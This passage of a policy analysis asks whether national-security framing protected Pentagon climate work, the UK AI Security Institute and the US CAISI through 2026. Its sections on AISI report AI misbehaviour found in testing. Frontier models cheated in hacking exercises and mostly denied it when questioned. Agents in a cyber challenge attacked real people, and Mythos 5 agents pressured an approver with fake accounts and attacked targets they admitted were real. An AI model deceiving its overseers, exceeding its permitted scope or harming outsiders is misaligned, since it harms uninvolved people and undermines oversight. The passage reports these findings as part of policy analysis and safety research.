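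Hegseth set out the policy in a memo issued on 17 March (Department of Defense, 2025). He declared climate considerations "unrelated to the Department's mission", ordered officials to delete them from mission statements and barred climate initiatives from the department's long-term budget. But he also wrote that the memo should not stop the department from assessing how weather affects operations, reducing weather-related risks or making bases more resilient. The table shows what happened to different kinds of work, based on Floodlight's October 2025 report and the Miami Herald's *Hegseth says climate change is ‘crap.'*, from April 2026.

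| Work | What the Pentagon did |
|---|---|
| Protecting bases from storms, floods and fires | Continued it in the name of "resilience" and "readiness" |
| Guidance for planning bases | Cut the word "climate", which had appeared 54 times, but kept the duty to plan for extreme weather |
| Research on how warming could cause instability abroad | Cancelled several studies |
| Climate plans of the armed services | Scrapped them and took them off public websites |
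| Online portal for climate data | Shut it down |
| Reducing the military's own emissions | Backed away from it |

It is unclear how much money climate work lost. The 2026 budget request proposed cutting $1.6 billion of "wasteful" climate spending, but Floodlight could trace little of that beyond a $6 million grant for Navy ships. Inside Climate News' *U.S. National Security Heads Turn Away from Climate Research as Threats Mount* reports that the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, which had listed warming as a top risk over the previous decade, did not mention it in 2025.

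Congress, meanwhile, kept funding some of the same work but described it differently. Conger (2025) notes in *Preparing for Disaster* that the defence act Trump signed that December had bipartisan support and prepared the forces for wildfires and natural disasters, whereas earlier acts had emphasised climate risk assessments and long-term resilience. Marks, a defence official, likewise told Congress that two of the department's research programmes address "extreme weather vulnerabilities".

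The security label did not itself protect climate work. The parts that survived were mostly those that commanders needed whatever the secretary believed about climate change, since aircraft can't use a flooded runway. A think tank's $2 million study of how rising seas could destabilise the Philippines, Guam and Japan lost its funding because of a word in its contract, even though it concerned a region where the United States expects to compete with China.

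Bret Strogen, who advised the Army on energy and sustainability in Trump's first term, partly blames the Biden administration. He thinks it may have made military programmes targets by attaching climate goals to them, including programmes that were not designed to cut emissions. That would help explain why the national-security label protected climate work under Mattis but not under Hegseth, though the two men's own opinions also explain much of the difference.

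Dropping the word "climate" also does harm. Military buildings are meant to last fifty years, as a former Army adviser points out in Scientific American's *Hegseth Orders Elimination of Climate Defense Planning*, and the weather will have changed by then. The Government Accountability Office reported in February 2026 that the military had not fully used climate projections in designing its facilities, and that bases had no guidance on how to use their resilience plans when rebuilding after a disaster. Some of these failings probably predate Hegseth, but they will be harder to correct now that his department has shut its climate-data portal.

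### What carries over to other causes

A security label seems to last only as long as the officials in charge accept it. At the Pentagon, it lasted through Trump's first term but not his second. Work is safer when it solves a problem the agency would have under any government. Research into dangers that are distant, or that fall mainly on other people, lacks that protection, yet it is often the work advocates wanted the label to protect.

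The timing of a change in vocabulary also matters. Climate advocates added "security" to "climate" after Republicans had already come to dislike the word "climate", which remained in contracts where hostile officials could find it. Programmes that used the term "resilience" fared better, though mostly by giving up their long-term focus.

Both cases also have unusual features. AIDS campaigners could offer cheap drugs, and most causes have nothing comparable. Climate policy threatened large industries and had divided the American parties for decades before 2025, so a cause without that history might keep the national-security label longer. The AI institutes were less partisan when they began, but much of their work concerns dangers that have not yet arrived, which makes it more like the cancelled research than like a flood wall.

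## Did the British institute's work survive?

Judging by the Pentagon's climate programmes, AISI's research on loss of control was its work most at risk after February 2025, because the danger lay mostly in the future and had no enemy behind it. But ministers kept funding it. By the end of 2026, AISI was studying how AI agents had turned on real people during its own tests, and its warnings about human control had reached the prime minister. AISI did stop studying bias. It is harder to say whether the word "security" protected the rest of its work, because it isn't clear that anyone in London was trying to shut the institute down.

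### What Kyle changed

Kyle announced the new name on 14 February 2025 in a speech that his department published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. The UK government said the new criminal misuse team would study, among other things, the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. AISI would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, on frontier models' scientific abilities that have both civilian and military uses. Kyle told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed.

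Besides ruling out work on bias and free speech, he promised that AISI's tests would not keep any product off the market.

The speech put more emphasis on loss of control than the new name suggests. Kyle told the conference that losing oversight and control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and had to be avoided at all costs. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, citing the International AI Safety Report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The Center for AI Policy had worried that AISI would now confine itself to harms with a clear perpetrator, but Kyle's statements ruled that out, at least on paper.

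Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, presented the new name as a correction, saying in the press release that the Institute's "focus from the start has been on security". Security was one of the concerns at the start. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces AISI to a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak remembers them describing profound implications for government, jobs and national security.

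Hogarth may have given a fair account of how the staff spent their time, but the institute's first remit was wider. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* raises the concern that the ability to build powerful systems "outpaces our ability to make them safe", and says the institute's findings were meant to inform regulation. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* recalls Sunak's promise that the institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

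Kyle's wording leaves it unclear how much AISI gave up. He told Onwurah that AISI "will not focus" on bias, but in his written statement to Parliament the same day, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said that the team's work "doesn't centre on" bias.

### The argument over bias

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that works on the social effects of data and AI, thought that cutting bias from AISI's scope was a serious loss. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes Michael Birtwistle, Ada Lovelace's associate director, who called fast action on criminal misuse laudable. But he was concerned that the government had promised to tackle harms such as bias through AISI and had not made clear who would deal with them instead. He also wanted somebody to study the effects of AI on inequality, jobs and the environment. The Independent reports his more tactical argument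 that scandals over biased AI in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands showed that neglecting the problem could turn the public against the technology altogether.

Kyle replied that his department handled these matters elsewhere, through a Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported work on solutions to discrimination, and a programme on AI assurance, meant to help the economy adopt AI responsibly. This only partly answers the question of who is responsible, because AISI gets access to leading models before their release, and a grant scheme for fairness projects does not obviously replace that. On jobs, Birtwistle eventually got more of what he wanted, but from a different body, the government's new AI Economics Institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces another £23 million for the institute over three years.

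Sources disagree even on whether the institute's remit narrowed or broadened. Birtwistle saw a significant narrowing, but OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, explains the new name as a sign of a broader mandate covering both safety and security. The entry also gives the wrong month for the renaming. The table compares the remit that Sunak and The Independent described with the work AISI listed in 2026.

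| Subject | Before the renaming | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Part of Sunak's remit | Outside AISI's focus |
| Crime | Part of the remit | A dedicated team, working with the Home Office |
| Wider effects on society | Part of the remit | Research on human influence and societal resilience |
| Autonomous AI | Part of the remit | Research on alignment, control and autonomy |
| Safety measures in models | Part of the remit | Research on safeguards |

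The work on bias is the only clear loss. Some of the remaining work has little to do with security in the usual sense, including a large study of how chatbots persuade people, which AISI published in the journal *Science*. For anyone who cares mainly about catastrophic risk, dropping bias was a small concession, and Drexel and Withers had recommended that separation in 2024. The loss fell on the members of the public Birtwistle referred to, those whom biased systems treat unfairly.

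### Money and staff

Four months after the renaming, the government's Spending Review gave AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT (2025), AISI's parent department, published the yearly figures that October. AISI had £66 million for 2025/26 and would then get £60 million in each of the next four years, a cut of about 9% in the first year. Inflation would reduce the value of the later payments, but the department expected its total research budget to grow in real terms. According to a footnote, AISI's money was meant "to maintain current operations".

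The settlement gave AISI some security, though nobody had decided to expand the institute. In June 2026 its website still advertised £66 million a year, although the plan for that year was £60 million. The funding was still large for this kind of work. *AI oversight*, a September 2026 opinion piece in Mint, called AISI the world's best-funded agency for testing the most advanced models.

A real increase came in the autumn 2026 Budget, when the chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million. If spread evenly over the three financial years to 2029/30, that would raise AISI's planned budget from £60 million to £100 million a year. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) records that Healey introduced the measures by calling national security the first duty of any government, so the framing was part of how he justified the spending to Parliament.

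But AISI already had "security" in its name when it received the flat settlement. By the autumn of 2026, the technology had changed and there had been a run of alarming incidents. The industry was also asking for more funding. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, calls the increase a "welcome win" because techUK had requested it in its own Budget submission.

There is no sign that AISI lost its scientists. It counted more than 100 technical staff in mid-2026. Its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

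### Research on loss of control

Three of the seven research areas that AISI gave as examples in mid-2026 concern loss of control. Its staff study how reliably AI systems behave as intended ("alignment"), look for ways to oversee a system that is somewhat misaligned ("control"), and measure whether a system could do AI research by itself, copy itself or evade attempts to control it ("autonomy"). AISI also had more than £15 million for grants. Its best-known fund, the Alignment Project, pays outside researchers. It opened in July 2025, five months after the renaming, with about £15 million from AISI and its partners.

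Some of AISI's most useful evidence on loss of control came from cyber tests. In July 2026 it checked whether five leading models would cheat in hacking exercises. Every one of them did, and most did not own up when questioned (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its own research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* of 4 August explains that staff had set AI agents a cyber challenge, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, to find out what an attacker could do with them. They ran the challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten runs (about 8%) an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it.

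The 8% comes from one challenge under deliberately permissive conditions, so it is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Because AISI could stop the agents quickly, the incident was milder than a full loss of control. Still, nobody had told the agents to attack anyone outside the test.

The worst case involved Mythos 5, a successor to that spring's Claude Mythos model. According to The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, agents running on it tried to get malicious code accepted and created fake accounts to pressure the person who had to approve it. The attempt did no real-world harm.

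In a follow-up experiment reported in October, AISI researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of what it had done so far and then either let it continue or asked whether going on to attack would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. Mythos 5 would agree that an attack was harmful and go ahead anyway, or it would wrongly conclude that the target was simulated. AISI found no cases in which it mistook a simulated target for a real one, as one would expect if the model were reasoning towards the answer that let it continue. Less capable Anthropic models showed the pattern less often.

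Anthropic responded that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but agreed that the failures were worth studying because they might not be limited to cyber tests.

The incident interrupted AISI's work for about two months. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened controls on internet access, set up real-time monitoring and reconsidered its test design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluations could resume. The autumn Budget then provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. National-security framing could evidently cover a danger without a foreign enemy, at least once the danger had caused an incident.

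In late November AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), raised the problem with the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their judgement that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The directors also thought that AI systems had come much closer in recent months to building their successors without human involvement. Burnham read a parliamentary committee their conclusion that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though AISI remained "highly uncertain".

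He then made human control of AI the main aim of Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), AISI was to publish details of new international standards before the group's next meeting. AISI therefore does not appear to have been forced to drop the subject.

### Cyber results on American models

Kyle had told his Munich audience that AISI could not publicly discuss the results of testing models from around the world, but would share them with allies. By 2026 AISI was publishing a good deal about named American models. In April the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that AI models were becoming able to do work that once required rare expertise. Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses* quotes the AISI finding behind the warning, that Mythos was "substantially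 more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model.

AISI also tracked the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete without help. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that this length had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and AISI found that the strongest models released since then were improving faster still.

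The most striking result came in December from Zero Energy, a simulated computer network that AISI had spent five months building. It was modeled on the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both took control of the protected research systems in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

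| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | – | – |

*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) quotes AISI as saying of the test, "It was solved the first time we used it". AISI's researchers cautioned that the models had no safeguards, that no human defenders were watching the network, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. They added that the network was small and unlike those of most companies. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But AISI had given the models no human help, thought that better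 tools or a larger budget would improve their results, and called the findings a floor.

These publications are relevant to an objection from Heidy Khlaaf, co-author of *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute. When AISI changed its name, Khlaaf (2025) warned that scrutiny "under the banner of security" could be piecemeal or superficial, and could lead to AI systems being cleared for defence use before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation, kept separate from partnerships with industry.

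AISI's reports on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra found problems with both models, which shows that it will publish findings that embarrass the companies it works with. But AISI mostly tests what models can do and whether they behave as intended. Good results on those tests don't establish that a model is reliable enough for a military system, which was Khlaaf's main concern. The government also didn't move towards the independence she asked for. Kyle had described AISI's work as rooted in its partnerships with AI companies, and AISI has since signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind.

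### Would AISI have survived under its old name?

The survival argument depends on a government that is hostile to "AI safety", and Britain did not obviously have one. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models, as quoted by the blogger oliritchie in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. A party with that policy had little reason to close a testing institute that did not regulate companies. AISI was also well connected in government. By May 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the AI adviser to Keir Starmer, then prime minister.

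There were some contrary signs in early 2025. Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" in his Munich speech, and earlier that week Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international AI agreement at a summit in Paris. Labour's promised regulation had still not appeared by the middle of 2026. These ministers found parts of the safety agenda awkward and might have let AISI decline, but they dropped the regulation and kept the institute, which suggests that they objected much more to burdens on companies than to tests.

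The US government is a better candidate for the hostile government. Axios reported the renaming alongside the Trump administration's turn away from safety and quoted US Vice President JD Vance, who had told the Paris summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". AISI depends on American companies for nearly everything it tests at the frontier. If the word "safety" had begun to irritate their government, a British minister had good reason to remove it from the institute's name. The change would then have been a diplomatic move, meant to protect the institute's access to models more than its existence. This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly timing.

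In the earlier break-even example, the label stopped being worthwhile once the chance of surviving without it passed 44%. For AISI under Labour, that chance was probably much higher. But the example also assumed that the label would reduce the work's value by 40%, and AISI seems to have lost far less. Most of the work was likely to survive with or without the label, so the label did little to help AISI at home and didn't harm it much.

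Later events fit this reading. When Burnham succeeded Starmer in July 2026, AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him, according to the Financial Times (quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*), but AISI carried on. He took up the subject in November, after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and the letter from AISI's directors, and called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The word "safety" had apparently done no lasting damage in Downing Street, and several news outlets had never stopped calling AISI the AI Safety Institute.

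AISI's weak point is its legal position, which the renaming did not change. It is still a directorate of DSIT, so a minister could close it as easily as Kyle renamed it. It also relies on voluntary agreements for access to models. In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, and the leader of the Liberal Democrats asked Burnham about it in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

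WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that by 12 October AISI was testing the latest generation of models, following work with leading developers and the American government. Ministers were also examining stronger legal protections. At the end of November Burnham was still asking the companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

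## Did the American institute's work survive?

After January 2025 the American government was openly hostile to "AI safety", which makes its institute a better test of the survival argument than the British one. CAISI survived the first year and a half of Donald Trump's second term and brought more companies into its testing programme. In June 2026, Trump gave the main decisions about the most capable models to other parts of the government, chiefly security agencies. CAISI still existed that November, but it had no permanent director, and several other bodies were doing work that had seemed to be CAISI's.

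### How the institute got through 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI directives within days of returning to office. In February 2025 the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left, and news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss hundreds of probationary employees. The institute was barely a year old and many of its staff were recent recruits, so the cuts could have emptied it. But the administration kept it open, and on 3 June Lutnick announced its new name and tasks.

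Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists CAISI's duties. CAISI was to help companies develop voluntary security standards, make voluntary agreements with AI developers, and lead "unclassified" evaluations of capabilities that might endanger national security. It would assess both American and foreign systems and work with the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies.

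In his statement, Lutnick complained that earlier officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation, but he also promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI "secure to our national security standards". He still accepted national security as a reason to test companies' products, though not as a reason to restrict the companies.

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the country to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers", as quoted by the Arms Control Association. But it also gave CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier models for national-security risks, in partnership with their developers, and named it among the agencies that should recruit leading AI researchers.

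The institute's history is the best evidence so far for the argument that national-security framing helps work on AI risk survive. Within six months of a hostile administration taking office, the institute had dropped the word "safety" and gained an official place in the new president's AI policy. Nearly all of its tasks concerned security or American competitiveness, and it seems unlikely that the administration would have kept a testing body that served neither purpose.

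Still, Lutnick offered more than a security mandate. All of CAISI's work with companies was voluntary, and he made it their first point of contact with the government. An administration that wanted to please AI companies might have kept such an office even without the security mandate. The new name also included "standards" and "innovation", which suggests that Lutnick thought those words would appeal to his party more than "security" would.

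### Five developers under agreement

By the spring of 2026 the arrangement seemed to be working. On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the institute since Biden's presidency, so five leading developers now gave it access to their models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could assess the models' underlying capabilities.

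NIST said CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. The new agreements also allowed testing in classified environments, which went beyond the "unclassified" evaluations in the 2025 list. Experts from other agencies could take part and gave regular feedback through the TRAINS taskforce, which CAISI still convened.

As announced, the arrangement was close to what advocates of the security label had hoped for. A civilian body remained in charge, with the companies' cooperation and the security agencies' help. But the White House was already preparing an executive order on advanced AI. Officials there told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources and reproduced in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns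 Grow*.

### What the June order assigned to whom

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its central provision concerns a new category, the "covered frontier model", defined as a model whose hacking abilities exceed some threshold. The order gives three officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring those abilities and setting the threshold. The officials are the treasury secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks.

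The NSA director alone decides whether a model belongs in the category, but must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, other Pentagon officials. The Commerce Department is not on that list, though an earlier part of the same section requires the three lead officials to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, while they design the process. CAISI is part of NIST, so it could contribute advice that way, but it is not named in the order.

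The three officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company could ask the government whether its model counted as "covered", and could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The company and the government would then choose those early partners together. The order rules out any mandatory licence or advance approval for new models.

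An earlier draft of the executive order, which Trump shelved in May, left CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, out of this section. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, identifies two notable changes between the draft and the final text. The final text added the commerce secretary to the officials who must be consulted, and it cut the government's period of access from 90 days to 30, though some people in the industry had wanted 14. Some officials had compared the planned oversight to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, but both versions of the text forbade that kind of system.

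Three days after the order, the White House issued a memorandum on the security agencies' own use of AI, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It does not mention the Commerce Department, NIST or CAISI, but the omission is less significant because most of the memorandum is about buying AI systems, training people to use them and building computing facilities for them. One section, however, comes close to CAISI's job. It directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which may include joint red-team exercises. Another section directs the NSA and the director of national intelligence to standardise test methods for AI in national security.

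| Task in the June documents | Who leads it | CAISI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which models are "covered" | NSA director | None stated |
| Designing the classified tests and the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Possible advice through NIST |
| Coordinating the search for software flaws and their repair | Treasury | None stated |
| Partnerships to protect American AI technology | Pentagon, Department of Energy, director of national intelligence and NSA | None stated |
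| Standard tests for AI in national security | NSA and director of national intelligence | None stated |

The memorandum also rescinded Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, whose instructions had led the institute to set up the TRAINS taskforce. This did not abolish the taskforce, but it removed a presidential document that the institute could cite when asking a security agency for help.

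Neither June document cancelled CAISI's existing duties. The order's tests cover only hacking, so CAISI kept its work on biological and chemical weapons. The memorandum partly addresses loss of control. It requires the security agencies' systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and tells agencies to prioritise research on those qualities. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. But these provisions apply to the AI that soldiers and spies use, and they don't assign anyone to check whether the public could lose control of a commercial model.

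CAISI's position was worse in practice than in the texts. While agencies carried out the order, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. In July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software flaws across the government. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that the Commerce Department took part but CAISI did not.

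### Three names and $10 million

CAISI was also struggling to keep a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took the job in April 2026, and the White House pushed him out after four days, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and surveillance, and Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked at Anthropic.

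Burns's removal shows how easily a quarrel elsewhere in the government could damage the institute. He lost the job because of his experience at a leading AI company, which is one of the most useful things a director of a testing body can have.

His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall approved the expansion in May and still had a role after the June order. That month, Straight Arrow News reports, the Commerce Department, citing national security, made Anthropic block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its strongest models. Fall was involved in talks with Anthropic's executives about restoring access, according to a Politico report cited by Financial Express. Lutnick lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks.

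This episode suggests that not all power over AI moved to the security agencies. The June order relied on companies' voluntary cooperation, while the Commerce Department had export controls and used them. The head of the department's small testing centre was useful in the negotiations because they required someone to discuss the models with the people who had built them.

Fall resigned in July, after three months, and the administration gave no reason. Arvind Raman took over as acting director while remaining director of NIST.

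The institute's third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, followed Trump's September order on official terminology. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, that order applied the term "Super Intelligence" to the same technologies as "artificial intelligence", though it asked officials to propose a new federal definition within 60 days. The first renaming had come with a new mission, but the second changed little besides the name.

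In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported a more serious change: the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The story relies on two former government officials who spoke anonymously. It fits the October report about three senior officials moving to the White House, although that report also relied on an unnamed source.

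Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might now alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since an office that works for the White House may be better funded but find it harder to deliver bad news.

The centre certainly needed the money, as its allocation was still $10 million a year, the same as its initial budget under Biden. The Associated Press puts this at about an eighth of the budget of the centre's British counterpart, AISI, while the Federation of American Scientists estimated roughly a tenth. At $1.33 to the pound, AISI's planned £60 million would be about $80 million, which fits the Associated Press's figure. If AISI receives its extra £120 million in equal parts over three years, the American budget will be about one-thirteenth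 of the British one.

Neither the security mandate nor the renamings changed the institute's budget. Funding seems to have followed the institute's political importance very loosely, if at all. In June 2026 the president considered testing advanced models urgent enough to issue an executive order on it. Five months later the institute, which had done more than 40 such tests, had the same allocation as when it started.

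### Who defended CAISI?

OpenAI was CAISI's most prominent defender. Days after Trump signed the order, the company published a policy blueprint calling for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that CAISI could carry out sophisticated tests and had good relationships with the leading developers. The company had also talked to administration officials about the importance of preserving CAISI's power.

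The company had its own reasons to favor CAISI. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that security officials might judge a model risky and slow its release, which could upset developers' plans. CAISI was a familiar partner with no power to delay a release, so a company might reasonably prefer it to the NSA even if it didn't care about public testing. Lehane's praise may be right, but it is weaker evidence of CAISI's quality than praise from someone with no stake in who does the testing.

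Some administration officials were also unhappy because they thought the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. They blamed Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, for extending his influence. Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had both pushed to give security more weight in model evaluation. The White House responded that the whole administration was working closely together.

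David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, feared that overzealous testing could slow innovation whether a civilian or a security agency ran it. So CAISI could not count on opponents of regulation in the administration to defend it against the NSA.

Both parties in Congress had already backed bills to write CAISI into law, and in August members began asking why it had stopped publishing. By then OpenAI had also asked for more money and support for the centre. Caroline Siegel Singh, who manages an AI and emerging technology programme at the Federation of American Scientists, told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" who would serve the public.

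CAISI had respectable support for a tiny office, but none of its supporters could give orders to the White House. The president's advisers could move its work by memorandum and its staff by request. A law defining CAISI's duties and its place in the Commerce Department would have made both moves harder, and almost two-thirds of voters in the AI Policy Institute's June poll favoured such a law.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

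At a lunch on 29 September, Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Trump called "morally binding". Executives from SpaceX (by then the owner of xAI), Meta, Nvidia, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI signed. Microsoft did not, although its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the lunch and the company had one of the May testing agreements.

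Under the terms described in Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and after release, with safeguards for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unauthorised access to computer systems. It should also set up an internal monitoring team, pay for independent assessments, and create an independent board committee to receive the results and see that the company fixes any problems.

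The companies were to hire their own auditors, although CAISI might have seemed the obvious outside assessor. Private auditors could examine internal procedures that CAISI has neither the staff nor the authority to inspect. But they depend on their clients for business, and a client can choose not to rehire them.

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, who had become director of national intelligence only that August, in charge of it. Clayton had an unusual background for an intelligence chief. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, he had spent most of his career as a corporate lawyer and had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, in Trump's first term.

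The other members included Vice President JD Vance and Bessent, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* also lists the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the head of the government's personnel office and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It had 120 days to study the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the government should do. If that period began with the announcement, the deadline was 1 February 2027.

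Clayton had explained his views to CNBC a few days earlier. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* quotes him saying that "super intelligence is a national security issue", which he gave as a reason not to pause development while other countries pressed ahead. He also thought existing laws on consumer protection and product liability could deal with much of the harm. His models for government policy were aviation and the financial markets, where officials had promoted an industry while protecting the public.

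Clayton treated the security label as a reason to keep building, which is not what the safety advocates who supported the label had intended. Loss of control stayed on the agenda, though. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), an article on a conservative website, reports that the force, at its first meeting in mid-October, asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". All three subjects overlap with CAISI's expertise, but the force assigned the study to the council.

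CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that members of the force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. By the end of that month, each company was to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its controls. Those controls had to include checks that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Unexpected access of this kind fairly describes what had gone wrong in that year's incidents. By 31 January 2027, each company was to have minimum internal standards and a board committee that would "aim" to review its compliance. In November, the Associated Press had noted that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the accord. The December dates helped with this, but the companies would still choose their own auditors and judge their own compliance.

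### Did the label bring the security agencies in?

There are two main explanations for what happened from June onwards. The first is that CAISI had justified its existence on national-security grounds, so the agencies responsible for national security were bound to claim its work eventually. The second is that Claude Mythos's hacking ability would have made the government turn to the NSA whatever the institute had called itself.

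The order's text favours the second explanation. If security agencies had been taking over a security institute, they would probably have taken its work on biological and chemical weapons too, but every substantive part of the order concerns hacking or defence against it. The Treasury's lead role is further evidence. A takeover by security agencies would not explain that role, because the Treasury is not a security agency in the usual sense. Fear that AI could break into banks would explain it, and the order lists community banks among the organisations that need better defences.

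The timing also fits Mythos better. The NSA had belonged to TRAINS since November 2024, and for about eighteen months it willingly took part in a group run by a civilian institute. The White House changed the arrangement within about eight weeks of Mythos appearing. The Wall Street Journal and the Arms Control Association both connect the change to the model.

The Arms Control Association names the dispute with Anthropic as another cause, one that had little to do with either explanation. The memorandum requires that no company be able to switch off or weaken an AI system the armed forces depend on, which reads like a response to Anthropic's conditions. CAISI probably also lost a director because of the dispute.

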